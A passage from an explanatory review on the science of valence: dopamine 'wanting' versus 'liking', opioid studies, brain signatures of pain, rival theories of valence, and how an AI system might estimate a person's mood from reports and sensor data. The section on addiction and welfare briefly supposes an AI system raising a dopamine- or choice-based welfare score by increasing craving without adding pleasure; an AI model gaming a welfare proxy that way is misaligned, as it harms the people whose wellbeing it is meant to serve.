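The learning rate is about 1.2% when rewards come once a minute and 11% when they come every ten minutes, given the best-fitting value of α₀ (0.00004). An observer who assumed a fixed learning rate would misjudge how fast expectations change, and therefore the size of each prediction error.

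Errors in predicting reward may also differ from errors in predicting feelings. Heffner, Frömer and colleagues (2025), in *Separable neural signals for reward and emotion prediction errors*, recorded electrical activity from people's scalps as they learned how a partner behaved. One brain response mostly followed reward prediction errors, while another more consistently followed the difference between how people expected to feel and how they felt. The separation was only partial, but it suggests that measuring reward prediction errors alone may miss part of what people learn from their feelings.

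### Wanting without liking

In the 1980s, most neuroscientists thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Kent Berridge thought so too, until he ran experiments on rats. Rats react to tastes much as babies do, licking their lips at something sweet and gaping at something bitter. Berridge expected drugs that block dopamine to suppress the rats' positive reactions to sugar, but the drugs made no difference.

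Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe a more drastic version of the experiment. Rats that had lost 98–99% of the dopamine in their striatum never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their own. They still licked their lips as usual when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths. After they learned to dislike the taste, they gaped at it, so the reaction was more than a fixed reflex to sugar. Other rats, whose dopamine was stimulated, worked harder for food and ate more of it, but they didn't show more pleasure at the taste.

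Robinson and Berridge conclude that dopamine drives "wanting", a pull towards rewards and the cues that predict them, and that "liking" depends on other systems. They use quotation marks because neither process has to be conscious. Dopamine often rises during pleasant experiences, but according to Berridge's *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018), this rise results from the reward and doesn't cause the pleasure.

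Researchers have found several places in the rat brain where they can increase liking. The best-studied of these hedonic hotspots occupies about one cubic millimetre of the nucleus accumbens. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes how an opioid drug injected there triples a rat's positive reactions to sugar. (The brain makes its own opioids, such as endorphins, which act on the same receptors as morphine.) In a similar-sized area further back, the same drug reduces positive reactions, and elsewhere in this part of the nucleus accumbens it doesn't change them. But wherever in this region the researchers injected the drug, the rats ate two to eight times as much as usual, so those injected in the area further back ate more while enjoying the taste less.

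Other hotspots lie in the ventral pallidum, a small structure near the nucleus accumbens, and in parts of the cortex. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* (2026) reports another. Most can amplify pleasure but aren't necessary for it. The exception is the ventral pallidum, where damage makes rats lose their normal reactions to pleasant tastes. People with damage there have reported a reduced ability to feel pleasure, according to *Can they Feel?*, a paper about patients who are conscious but can't move or speak.

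The main weakness of this research is that lip-licking may not mean that an animal feels anything. Infants born without most of the upper brain show simple versions of the same reactions, which the brainstem can apparently produce by itself. Lip-licking is good evidence that a rat's brain has registered a taste as pleasant, but hotspot experiments can't show whether the rat consciously enjoys it.

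### Addiction, choice and welfare

Addiction may be the clearest human example of wanting without liking. Robinson and Berridge propose that repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems overreact to drugs and to reminders of them. The change can last for years. A former user who comes across such a reminder may feel an intense urge to take the drug, even if they expect little pleasure from it.

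In one experiment, cocaine users could press either of two buttons for an injection. On one day, one button delivered salt water and the other a dose of cocaine too small to have any detectable effect on their feelings or heart. The users pressed the cocaine button more, even though they said that both buttons were worthless and that they had been trying them equally often. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they described as a placebo, but not for an actual placebo.

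The older explanation is that people start taking drugs for pleasure and continue in order to escape withdrawal. It gives feelings a much larger role, since someone who takes a drug to relieve misery does feel better. Robinson and Berridge accept that this explains much drug use, but point out that people relapse months after withdrawal ends and withdrawal from cocaine can be fairly mild. Their theory also applies only to a minority of users. Between 25% and 40% of people who try heroin become addicted, and many who misuse drugs in their twenties stop without help.

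If Robinson and Berridge are right about even some cases, a welfare metric based on dopamine would be badly wrong in those cases. A cue that triggers a craving would raise the score, and a sensitised user would score higher than someone who enjoys the drug but doesn't crave it. A metric based on choices would have the same flaw. This might be hard to notice in ordinary life, because people mostly want what they like. But an AI system that learned to increase wanting directly could raise either score without giving anyone more pleasure.

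### Drugs that change dopamine in people

The rat experiments suggest that raising dopamine in people should make them want things more without making them happier. To test this, researchers often use L-DOPA, which the brain turns into dopamine.

Liggins, Pihl and colleagues (2012), in *The Dopamine Augmenter L-DOPA Does Not Affect Positive Mood*, gave 48 healthy volunteers a placebo or one of two doses of L-DOPA and asked about their mood over nearly three hours. Neither dose improved it. They also listed earlier studies of drugs that increase dopamine or imitate its effects. Of the 21 comparisons that reported positive mood, 17 found no change, four found a worse mood and none found a better one. With only 16 people per group, Liggins and colleagues could easily have missed a small effect. Nausea and drowsiness also limit how much of these drugs researchers can give.

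In *Dopaminergic Modulation of Decision Making and Subjective Well-Being* (2015), Rutledge and colleagues had 30 healthy adults play a gambling game like the one in their original happiness study, once on L-DOPA and once on a placebo. On L-DOPA, the players took more risks to win money but not to avoid losing it. They were also happier after small wins than on the placebo, according to the Society for Neuroscience's *High Levels of Dopamine May Lead to Increased Risk-Taking* (2015). Large wins made players happier than small ones on the placebo, but both made them equally happy on L-DOPA.

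This shows that dopamine can influence reported happiness. It is compatible with the null result for mood because Liggins and colleagues asked how people felt in general, while Rutledge and colleagues asked how they felt during a series of wins and losses. L-DOPA removed the difference in happiness between small and large wins rather than simply raising happiness. The researchers speculated that it made dopamine release similar for both. A happiness equation with weights estimated while someone took a placebo would probably be wrong about the same person on L-DOPA.

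Dopamine also seems to affect how much people look forward to things. In *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans* (2009), people who imagined future events while on L-DOPA then expected more pleasure from them. This fits the idea that dopamine makes rewards more attractive in advance. The effect would also raise the expectations against which people later compare the events.

The strongest evidence against a clean separation between pleasure and wanting comes from music. In *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), 27 people listened to music in three sessions, after taking L-DOPA, the dopamine blocker risperidone or a placebo. Compared with the placebo, L-DOPA increased both their pleasure and their motivation to hear the music, and risperidone reduced both. Risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors, so its effect may not come from dopamine alone,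 but this doesn't explain the effect of L-DOPA. Enjoying a song may involve a lot of anticipation, which would give dopamine a larger role than it has in enjoying the taste of sugar.

Opioids appear to contribute as well. *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors* (Putkinen, Seppälä and colleagues, 2025) reports signs of opioid release in brain scans of people listening to music they enjoyed. As with dopamine, such scans can't show whether the release causes the pleasure.

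### Blocking opioids

If pleasure depends on opioids, blocking their receptors should make rewards less enjoyable. In *Hedonic processing in humans is mediated by an opioidergic mechanism*, Buchel, Miedl and Sprenger (2018) found that an opioid blocker reduced the pleasure people got from erotic pictures. It also reduced activity in several reward-related brain regions when the pictures appeared, but not while people were waiting for them. This is what one would expect if opioids affect liking more than anticipation.

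Two larger studies found no effect on reported liking. In one, *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption* (Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues, 2020), 131 people took a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo. They squeezed a handle to earn chocolate milk or a gentle stroke on the arm, while electrodes recorded the muscles they used to smile and frown. Both drugs made people squeeze more weakly for the milk, with average effort scores of 75.0 and 73.5, compared with 80.2 on the placebo. Neither drug changed how much people said they wanted or liked the rewards. People on the placebo smiled more at rewards they liked more. This relationship reversed in people on the opioid blocker, but the result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

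Soutschek, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Opioid antagonism modulates wanting-related frontostriatal connectivity*, found almost the reverse of what the animal research predicts. They asked 116 people how much they wanted and liked everyday objects such as candles and batteries. The opioid blocker lowered average ratings of wanting from 4.9 to 4.5 on a ten-point scale but didn't affect liking. The dopamine blocker affected neither. However, both this study and Korb and colleagues' study used amisulpride as the dopamine blocker, and it can increase dopamine transmission at low doses. Korb and colleagues describe their dose as relatively low. The lack of an effect is therefore weak evidence that dopamine doesn't matter. It is also unclear how much pleasure people get from looking at everyday objects.

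Stimulating opioid receptors doesn't always increase liking. In *Opioid-blunted cortisol response to stress is associated with increased negative mood*, people who had been through a stressful experience wanted their preferred kind of touch more after taking morphine, but the drug had no significant effect on how much they liked it.

Meier, Eikemo and Leknes (2021) concluded in their review, *The Role of Mu-Opioids for Reward and Threat Processing in Humans*, that opioids modestly increase both liking and wanting, especially for the best rewards on offer. But people still enjoy rewards a great deal when a drug has blocked 90–100% of the relevant receptors. In at least three studies, people given such a drug enjoyed being stroked as much as usual, or more. *Opioid Regulation of Social Homeostasis* also describes the effects on reward as typically small and variable. Most of the studies that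 Meier and colleagues reviewed had between 10 and 50 participants, which is a small sample for detecting small effects.

One reason for the weaker results in people is that a pill reaches the whole brain. In rats, the same opioid drug increases liking in one spot and reduces it a short distance away, so the effects of a pill could partly cancel. Nobody yet knows whether people have such hotspots, because current methods can't test tiny areas of the human brain in the same way. Even an accurate measure of total opioid release would therefore be hard to interpret as a measure of welfare, because its effect on pleasure could depend on where the release took place.

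### Looking for a common pattern

Pleasure may depend on a pattern of activity across the brain rather than a single chemical. Brain scanners can record such patterns, though functional MRI, the most common method, measures changes in blood oxygen rather than the firing of neurons. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* (2015) lists regions where activity varies with how pleasant a reward is, including parts of the cortex, the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum, the amygdala and areas of the brainstem. Activity in a region can vary with pleasure even if that region doesn't produce it.

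*The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect* (Lindquist et al., 2016) analyzed 397 imaging studies with a total of 6,827 participants. It found little evidence for a region that becomes more active as experiences get better, or for separate regions for good and bad feelings, though one might hope to find one of these arrangements if valence were a single quantity. The same broad set of regions was active in pleasant and unpleasant states. The two states could still differ in fine patterns of activity within a region, which a method that averages the locations of activity across studies can't detect.

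Studies that analyse patterns of brain activity have had more success. Chikazoe and colleagues (2014), in *Population coding of affect across stimuli, modalities and individuals*, scanned people while they looked at pictures and tasted liquids. In the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies just above the eyes, experiences that people rated as similarly pleasant produced similar patterns, even when one was a picture and the other a taste. Patterns from some participants also helped to predict how pleasant an experience was for others. This is some of the best evidence for a shared code, though pictures and tastes cover a narrow range of pleasures.

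Researchers have made more progress with pain. To make a brain signature, they train a statistical model to predict people's ratings from the activity of many small areas of the brain at once, then test it on people whose data were not used in training. Wager and colleagues (2013) did this in *An fMRI-Based Neurologic Signature of Physical Pain*, with 114 participants across four studies. In a new group, the signature correctly identified 93% of the cases of painful heat (its sensitivity) and 93% of the cases of harmless warmth (its specificity). The signature's response weakened when people received an opioid painkiller.

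The signature was less reliable at distinguishing physical pain from another unpleasant experience. Researchers showed participants who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up photographs of their former partners. Sensitivity was 85% and specificity 73%, so the signature misclassified the response to the photographs as physical pain in about a quarter of cases. Accuracy was 95% when the task was only to pick which of two scans from the same person showed physical pain. Measuring welfare in daily life would be harder, because an observer rarely has a second scan of the same person for comparison.

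A second signature, for negative feelings evoked by disturbing pictures, hardly responds to pain. Chang and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, trained it on 121 people and tested it on 61 others. It distinguished strong from weak negative feelings with 93.5% accuracy, and feelings about pictures from physical pain with 92% accuracy. This specificity makes it less useful as a general measure of how bad an experience feels. Čeko and colleagues (2022) trained models on several kinds of unpleasant experience together, including pain, sounds and images. They found a pattern common to all the kinds and patterns specific to each, so a general signal of negative feeling may exist alongside the specialised ones.

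These findings do not establish that scans can compare what different people feel. Hoeppli and colleagues (2022) applied painful heat to 101 people, whose ratings of the same temperatures differed widely. In each person, brain activity reflected small changes in temperature, but the researchers found none that explained why some people reported much more pain than others. A brain signature can therefore track changes in one person's pain without showing which of two people is suffering more.

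### From a brain pattern to a feeling

In most imaging experiments, researchers produce a known experience, for example by applying painful heat, and record the brain's response. A welfare metric has to infer the experience from the recording instead, which neuroscientists call reverse inference. This inference is reliable only if few other experiences produce the same brain activity.

Activity in the striatum can be an unreliable measure of happiness, even though it predicted later happiness ratings in the original gambling study. Soutschek and colleagues found that this activity was related to both wanting and liking, but they could not link it to either one after removing what the two ratings had in common. Liggins and colleagues point out that unpleasant events can also release dopamine in the striatum. A burst of activity there could therefore mean that someone is enjoying a meal, craving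 a cigarette or reacting to a threat.

Even an accurate signature can mislead when the feeling it detects is rare. Suppose a system uses the pain signature, with its 93% sensitivity and specificity, to check on people who are in pain 5% of the time. In 1,000 checks, they are in pain during 50, and the signature detects about 47 of those. It also gives a false alarm in 7% of the other 950, or about 67 cases. So when the signature indicates pain, the person is in pain only 41% of the time. In an experiment where half the trials are painful, the figure would be 93%. Daily life includes itches, arguments and hard exercise, so the rate of false alarms could well be higher than in the laboratory.

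Some researchers hope that brain measures could correct people's own accounts of how they feel. Suppose a man rates his pain at 2 out of 10, but a brain signature of pain, applied to his scan, gives 6. He may be hiding his pain out of pride, or the signature may not work well on him. Researchers accepted the signature because it matched what people reported, and during training they counted any disagreement with a report as the signature's error. They therefore have little reason to trust the signature over his report now.

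A signature can still help with some mistakes. Because it is trained on reports from many people, one person's careless answers have little influence on it, and a large disagreement between the signature and someone's report could be a good reason to ask that person again. But training can't remove a bias that most people share. For example, if people tend to overstate how much they enjoy things they have chosen, and brain activity differs between chosen and unchosen things, the signature's estimates of that enjoyment will also be too high.

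Researchers would need other evidence about the feeling to show that a scan is right and a report is wrong, and that evidence is often ambiguous. Korb and colleagues found that the opioid blocker changed how people smiled at rewards but not how they rated them, and interpreted this as a loss of pleasure that the ratings had missed. The drug might instead have changed people's expressions without changing their enjoyment. A brain signature trained on the smiles would favour the first interpretation and one trained on the ratings would favour the second, so neither could show which is correct.

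## Rival accounts of valence, and cases that tell the models apart

A brain scan can't show which theory of valence is right if researchers have to check the scan against people's reports. Researchers can also compare theories by applying them to episodes whose valence is obvious, such as years of steady pain. All three formulas have trouble explaining that case, and some rival theories explain it better.

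### A description or a command

Carruthers thinks an unpleasant experience represents something as bad for the organism and a pleasant one represents something as good. The organism doesn't need a concept of badness for this, just as a person can see that one flock of birds is larger than another without counting. Natural selection fixed the value of some things, such as food for a hungry animal, and animals learn the value of others. In Carruthers's example, someone who vomits after eating a chicken salad can't bear the thought of chicken for weeks.

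His best argument is based on the role of valence in choice and learning. People choose by imagining their options and comparing how good each one seems, and they learn from outcomes that feel better or worse than expected. Both processes are useful only because valence carries information about what is good for the organism. According to the leading theories of how mental states get their content, that is enough to make valence a representation of value.

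Imperativists think valence is more like an instruction. According to *More of me! Less of me! Reflexive imperativism about affective phenomenal character* (Barlassina and Khan Hayward, 2019), an unpleasant experience has the content "less of me!" and a pleasant one "more of me!", where "me" is the experience itself. Barlassina, in *Valence*, supports this with the case of someone who eats a hot pepper and gulps milk, knowing that their mouth is undamaged. If the unpleasantness were a report of damage, this knowledge should remove the reason to drink. An instruction can't be false, so knowing that there is no damage doesn't undermine it. Carruthers could reply that the report persists like an optical illusion, but people don't usually act on an illusion once they know it is one.

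Martínez and Barlassina (2026), in *The informational profile of valence*, offer a more general argument. They propose that a mental state is an instruction if it carries more information about what the person will do than about the world. Seeing a tree reveals a lot about the surroundings and little about what the person will do next, while a motor command does the opposite. In a 1976 experiment, warmth felt pleasant to people whose bodies were cold and unpleasant to people who were overheated, and the reverse held for cool temperatures. So knowing only that someone finds a temperature pleasant reveals almost nothing about how warm they or their surroundings are, but it suggests that they will seek more of it.

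A defender of Carruthers can answer that the pleasure carries information about the combination of body temperature and stimulus temperature. Martínez and Barlassina object that this combination is an arbitrary list of two cases, a cold body with a warm stimulus or a hot body with a cool one. Their argument is weaker than it first appears, because homeostatic theory identifies a property that both cases share, which is that the stimulus brings the body closer to its setpoint.

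Each theory also has its own difficulty. If an unpleasant sight were an instruction to see less of it, people wouldn't stare at gruesome accidents. Carruthers has to explain how a kind doctor and a sadistic one can both see that an injury is bad, although only the kind doctor finds the sight unpleasant. He distinguishes judging that something is bad from its seeming bad in the way that matters for valence. This accounts for the two doctors, but "seeming bad" is then hard to explain without mentioning unpleasantness. In *Towards Affective-Evaluativism*, Mitchell (2024) makes a related complaint that existing theories of this type pay too little attention to the affective side of pain.

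Neither theory comes with a formula. To compute a score, someone would still have to estimate how bad a thing seems to a person, or how strong the instruction is.

### Mood as momentum

In *Mood as Representation of Momentum* (2016), Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues propose that mood sums up recent prediction errors and so reflects whether things are getting better or worse. Suppose an animal finds more fruit than it expected on the first few trees it visits in spring. The other trees probably have more fruit than it expected too. A good mood makes each new fruit seem better than it is, so the animal raises its expectations for all the trees faster than it would by learning about each one separately. Once its expectations match the amount of fruit on the trees, the mood is no longer useful and should fade.

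One experiment they cite tested whether mood affects how people value later rewards in this way. People played one set of slot machines, won or lost $7 on a wheel of fortune, and then played a second set with similar odds. Among players who described themselves as emotionally unstable, the winners preferred the second set and the losers the first.

The theory also explains how a low mood can last. Suppose outcomes of +1 and −1 are equally likely, and a woman moves her expectation 20% of the way towards each good outcome but only 10% of the way towards each bad one. Her expectation settles at about +0.33, although the average outcome is zero. Her average prediction error is then −0.33, and it stays there as long as she keeps learning this way.

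Some evidence suggests that mood follows the average level of outcomes instead of their momentum. Vinckier, Rigoux and colleagues (2018), in *Neuro-computational account of how mood fluctuations arise and affect decision making*, had 23 people rate their mood during a quiz rigged to produce runs of right and wrong answers. The best model used only the feedback, without expectations or prediction errors, as did the best model in the later comparison by Carrillo and colleagues. Vinckier and colleagues also found that a good mood made feedback seem better, while Carrillo and colleagues found no such effect on average and showed in simulations that the effect is hard to estimate.

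*Mood fluctuations shift cost–benefit tradeoffs in economic decisions* proposes that mood represents the average reward a person can expect after subtracting risk, time and effort. People in a better mood decided faster and more often chose rewarding options that involved risk, time or effort. Eldar and colleagues' model doesn't predict this, because in that model mood affects only learning. However, the researchers changed people's moods with unrelated feedback, so their experiment tested how mood affects choices, not how mood forms.

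### Distance from a goal

In the goal-directed theory of the psychologist Agnes Moors, feelings depend on how far a person is from their goals and on whether they have a promising way to reach them. Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*, turned this into a computer model. For a single goal of importance v, the simplest version is

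affect = −v·D + v·p while the goal is unmet

affect = +v once it is met

where D is the distance from the goal and p is the probability that the best available action will achieve it.

In one simulation, an agent wants to throw a six, the goal has an importance of 1, and every other result counts as a distance of 5. Before the agent learns that it can throw the die, its affect is −5. The chance to throw raises this to −5 + 1/6, or about −4.83. Throwing a six then raises it to +1, and any other result returns it to −5. In another simulation, the agent walks along a corridor and has a 10% risk of falling into a trap at each step. One step from the end, its affect is −1 + 0.9 = −0.1, and if it falls into the trap there, its affect drops to −8. The model thus produces both rising anticipation and a sharp drop after failure without a special rule for either.

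The main attraction of this theory is that an unmet goal stays bad however long the person has expected it to remain unmet. But Hilpert and colleagues have not yet compared the model with human data, and some of its behaviour follows from arbitrary choices. Distance can reach 5 or more while probability can't exceed 1, so hope hardly affects the total. There is also a sudden jump at the goal, from just below zero when the agent has almost reached it to +1 when it arrives. Applying the model to a person would require a list of their goals and how much each matters.

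### Concepts and symmetry

The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that the brain has no built-in circuits for fear or anger. In her theory of constructed emotion, the brain interprets sensations from the body using concepts learned from experience, so a racing heart can become fear in one setting and excitement in another. The best argument for this theory is that researchers have struggled to find a pattern of brain activity or bodily change that always accompanies a given emotion. Its main limitation as an account of valence is that it explains what makes a feeling fear rather than anger, but largely takes for granted that feelings are pleasant or unpleasant.

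Interpretation can also affect valence. Carruthers remarks that jumping out of an aeroplane may be terrifying or exhilarating, depending on whether the person believes their parachute works. A formula with only heart rate and altitude as inputs would not account for that belief.

Michael Johnson introduced the Qualia Research Institute's (QRI) symmetry theory of valence in 2016. He starts from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness that aims to find a mathematical object that perfectly represents what an experience is like. He reasons that if such an object exists, it must encode how pleasant the experience is, and he proposes that the pleasantness lies in the object's symmetry. This would give one definition of valence for every conscious being, whatever its body or brain is like, without referring to needs, goals or predictions.

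Nobody has such an object for even one human experience, so nobody can calculate its symmetry. People who apply the theory use something measurable instead. According to QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, they usually assume that symmetry in what a person senses, such as music, carries over to the experience. The metronome is a counterexample to this assumption too.

Critics say the theory lacks experimental support and doesn't explain why symmetry would influence learning and choice, as pleasure does. Its defenders answer that they want to know how the brain implements pleasure, not just which parts are involved. Johnson has suggested testing the theory by creating symmetrical brain states and asking people how they feel, but *A Review of Principia Qualia* argues that a correlation between symmetry and reported feelings would reveal little without a broader theory of consciousness.

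### Four episodes

The differences between these accounts are easiest to see when we apply them to the same events:

- A hungry traveller is 40 units short of energy. She eats a meal that supplies exactly 40 and is exactly what she expected.
- A man has had back pain of the same intensity for years, and he expects it to continue.
- A smoke alarm wakes a woman at night, and she then learns that her neighbour has burned some toast.
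- Another woman spends a contented afternoon reading in her garden, and nothing surprising happens.

The table gives scores for the traveller as she eats and for the woman with the alarm as she hears about the toast. The free energy scores are measured against people's forecasts and leave out their preferences for now. For the goal-directed theory, each person has one relevant goal with an importance of 1. The man is 5 units from his goal and has no treatment to try. The units differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

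| Episode | Fall in drive | Reward prediction error | Fall in free energy | Representation of value | Goal-directed theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected meal | +40 | 0 | 0 | good | +1 |
| Constant, expected pain | 0 | 0 | 0 | bad | −5 |
| Relief after a false alarm | 0 | positive | positive | good | +1 |
| Uneventful afternoon | 0 | 0 | 0 | mildly good | +1 |

All three main formulas give the man in pain the same score as the woman in her garden. Both rivals distinguish the two cases, as does imperativism. Imperativism gives the same result as Carruthers's theory in every row, because whatever seems good to a person also comes with an instruction to have more of it. These episodes therefore can't show which of those two theories is right.

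A pure prediction-error theory has trouble explaining the traveller's enjoyment of her meal, since any positive prediction error occurred when she ordered. The happiness equation from the gambling studies avoids this problem by giving guaranteed rewards their own weight. A free-energy theorist can also give the meal a positive score by adding a built-in preference for being well fed.

Drive reduction does not explain the woman's relief, because her bodily needs were the same before and after she heard about the toast. Prediction errors can explain it, since if the alarm lowered the value of her situation by 50, the news about the toast raises it by 50. Ignoring discounting, the fright and the relief cancel, so the night scores zero. The goal-directed theory gives her +1 for being safe, but it would have given her the same +1 before the alarm, and relief usually feels better than ordinary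 safety. The computational version of that theory has also so far handled only actual events, so applying it to a fire she merely feared stretches it.

### Constant, expected pain

The man scores zero under each formula for a different reason. His body is no further from its ideal state than it was yesterday, his pain is no worse than he expected, and his predictions are as accurate as before. If his welfare is the sum of his scores over time, ten years of pain add nothing to it.

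The problem remains even though real pain fluctuates. If the man's expectations are right on average, his good and bad surprises cancel out. If he learns in the lopsided way described above, his average error is negative, but it doesn't depend on how much he hurts. Pain that varies between 1 and 3 out of 10 gives the same average error as pain that varies between 7 and 9.

Expecting pain also tends to make it worse (the nocebo effect). Suppose a hot probe normally hurts 5 out of 10, but a patient who expects a 7 feels a 6. The pain is milder than he expected, so his prediction error is +1. A second patient expects a 5, feels a 5 and has an error of zero. The formula therefore gives a better score to the patient in more pain.

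The simplest repair is to add a baseline, as the happiness equation does. Fitting that equation to the man's ratings would give him a low baseline. Some evidence suggests that a person's baseline lasts. When Carrillo and colleagues repeated their tasks after two weeks, people's estimated baselines correlated with their earlier ones at 0.59 in the quiz and 0.46 in the puzzles, though not significantly in the lottery. But the equation would reflect the man's pain only because he had already reported it. If a new drug halved his pain, the equation couldn't predict how far his baseline would rise, so someone would have to ask him again.

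Scoring the level of drive instead of its changes would give him −5 for every hour of pain. As with hunger, though, the contented afternoon would still score only zero. The level can also be hard to determine. The person who ate the hot pepper was in pain without any damage, and chronic pain can continue long after an injury has healed, so a measure based on the state of the man's tissues might give him a zero as well. We could treat pain itself as the regulated variable, with a setpoint of zero, but then we would need to know how much pain he is in before we could calculate how bad he feels.

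A prediction-error theorist's nearest equivalent is to score expected value. If each hour of pain is worth −1 and the discount factor is 0.9, endless pain has a value of −10. Scoring value fits the conditioning studies in which feelings followed value rather than changes in value. But the last hour of a pain that is about to stop has a value of only −1, although it may hurt as much as any other. The tenfold difference would make sense only if most of the man's suffering were dread of the hours to come.

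A different reply, from active inference, is that the brain has a permanent, built-in preference for being free of pain. In the maze example, the empty arm has a surprise of 4.14 however often the agent ends up there. The man's free energy would likewise stay high for as long as his pain lasted. But it still wouldn't rise or fall, so Joffily and Coricelli's definition would still give a valence of zero. The reply therefore works only if valence depends on the level of free energy.

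As with the thirsty prisoner, the built-in preference provides nearly all of the explanation. A theorist who relies on it also has to explain why it never adapts when other preferences do. Carruthers's explanation is that natural selection fixed the disvalue of bodily damage. An active inference theorist who adopted this explanation would have an account of the case much like his.

Prediction-error accounts could be repaired in a similar way, by comparing outcomes with what the person aspires to as well as what they expect. In the simulations in *The pursuit of happiness*, such comparisons helped agents learn faster in many environments, which suggests why a brain might make them. But an observer would then have to estimate the man's aspirations too, and if those fell over the years, his score would improve even though his back hurt as much as before.

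The last reply is based on low precision. Hesp and colleagues propose that people feel bad when they lack confidence in their plans, and the man has no confidence that anything he does will help. *How mood tunes prediction* describes a related proposal, in which a depressed person is certain that the world will be unpredictable. Someone can then predict their own misery perfectly and still be in a low mood.

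This captures the hopelessness that often comes with chronic pain, but not the pain. A woman in labour may be in agony even though she is fully confident that everything will go well, and a writer who has lost all hope of publishing a novel may be in no pain. In the runway experiments, people's estimated decision uncertainty was also almost unrelated to how anxious or uncomfortable they felt. The goal-directed theory distinguishes pain from hopelessness, scoring the man at −5 if he has nothing left to try and at −4.2 if he has a treatment he thinks is 80% likely to work.

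On Barlassina's account, people can also suffer without any hope of relief. When someone has been miserable for months and nothing has helped, their decision-making may in effect stop responding to the misery, but the misery is still a command for less of that feeling. If that is right, a patient who has stopped complaining and looking for treatment may be suffering as much as ever. This case is in some tension with Martínez and Barlassina's argument, because the patient's unpleasant feeling carries very little information about what he will do.

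The rival theories get the man's case right partly because neither solves the difficult problem of measuring how bad his pain is. Carruthers's theory implies that his pain seems bad to him, but not how bad. The goal-directed theory gives an exact number, but only if we know how far he is from being free of pain, and in practice the best source for that would be his own rating.

### What experiments could settle

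An experiment could test whether mood follows momentum or the average level of outcomes. Researchers could raise the payoffs in a game and keep them high. If mood follows momentum, as Eldar and colleagues propose, it should return to baseline once players' expectations catch up, whereas if it follows the average, it should stay high. Because mood tends to sink during these games anyway, the experiment would need a control group whose payoffs never change.

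Researchers can also test how expectation affects pain by applying the same heat to people who expect different amounts of it. If valence is purely a prediction error, people who expect the most heat should suffer least. The nocebo effect already counts heavily against this prediction. The goal-directed theory has not faced a comparable test, but Hilpert and colleagues designed their tasks to be simple enough for people to do. Asking players how they feel before and after they learn that they can throw the die would show how much weight to give hope relative to distance from the goal.

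Carruthers and the imperativists interpret the same findings in opposite ways. Both sides accept that the orbitofrontal cortex is central to valence. Carruthers notes that neuroscientists think it encodes value and that it isn't among the areas that plan movements or maintain goals. Martínez and Barlassina respond that an abstract instruction such as "less of this" needn't involve those areas, and that what neuroscientists call value is whatever guides choice, which an instruction can do. More scans won't help until the two sides agree on what makes a brain state a description or an instruction. Martínez and Barlassina's test, which compares information about behaviour with information about the world, is reasonable, but the temperature experiment showed that its result depends on which facts about the world we count.

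Other disagreements come from using the word "valence" for different things. In *Valence & Normativity*, it refers to a learned value that the brain attaches to thoughts, so the moon seems cool because the thought of it has acquired a positive value. Someone who instead uses the word for the signal that drives learning could accept a score of zero for the man with back pain, since his brain has nothing new to learn from another day of it. Similarly, a theory of mood could correctly classify his mood as neutral, because a person can be in an ordinary mood while his back hurts. The zero is a mistake only if it is meant to measure how he feels, which is what a welfare metric needs to measure.

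## How an AI system would estimate one person's valence

The man with back pain could tell an AI system how he feels, but not every minute. Between reports, the system would have to infer his feelings from things it can measure, such as what he writes, how he moves and how fast his heart beats.

### From data to a running score

Suppose the woman from the bakery lets a system track her mood. Several times a day, she gets a prompt on her phone and rates her happiness from 0 to 100, while a wristband records her heart rate and movements. The system also needs a model that connects events with feelings, such as the happiness equation. To fit the model to her, it tries many values for her baseline, weights and forgetting factor, and keeps the ones that best predict her ratings. With those values, it can estimate how she feels between prompts.

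Each estimate needs a margin of error. Suppose that at noon the fitted model predicts a happiness of 58, with a typical error of 10 points, while the wristband data suggest 40, with a typical error of 20. If the two errors are independent, the best way to combine the estimates is to divide each by its squared error:

estimate = (58/10² + 40/20²) / (1/10² + 1/20²) = 54.4

The typical error of the combined estimate is 8.9 points. If no data arrive for four hours, the error grows, perhaps to 13 points, because her mood may have changed. She then answers a prompt with 30. If her answers have a typical error of 5 points, the estimate falls by 21 points to about 33, a far larger change than the wristband produced.

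The margin of error describes how far the score is likely to be from what she would report. It doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong about what valence is. It is also too small if the same source of error affects both estimates.

Hur, Heffner and colleagues (2024) carried out much of this procedure in *Language sentiment predicts changes in depressive symptoms*, with groups of 179 and 288 people. They fitted a version of the happiness equation to each person's ratings during a decision-making task. It accounted for an average of 53% of the variation in a person's ratings in one group and 55% in the other. That is a good fit for this kind of model, but at 53% the errors are still about 69% as large as they would be from always guessing the person's average rating.

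The participants also spent less than ten minutes writing about their past two weeks. People who wrote more positively tended to have a higher baseline in the fitted equation (correlations of 0.40 and 0.25), but tone was almost uncorrelated with how strongly prediction errors affected their mood (−0.08 and −0.004). A system that read someone's messages could make a rough guess at their baseline, but it would have to learn their sensitivity to prediction errors in some other way.

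### Why behaviour doesn't reveal values

Constant questions are a nuisance, so it would be convenient to learn what people value just by watching them. Inverse reinforcement learning attempts this by working backwards from an agent's behaviour to the reward function that would explain it. The difficulty is that many combinations of beliefs and values lead to the same behaviour. If a woman leaves her umbrella at home, there are at least two explanations:

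- She wants to stay dry and believes that it will be sunny.
- She wants to get wet and believes that it will rain.

An observer could settle this case by finding out which forecast she had seen. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that a deeper version of the problem has no such solution. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which is the procedure, biases included, that turns what the person wants into what they do. The person's behaviour is then p(R). For any planner, we can define an opposite planner, −p, which treats every reward function as p would treat its negative. It follows that

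(−p)(−R) = p(R)

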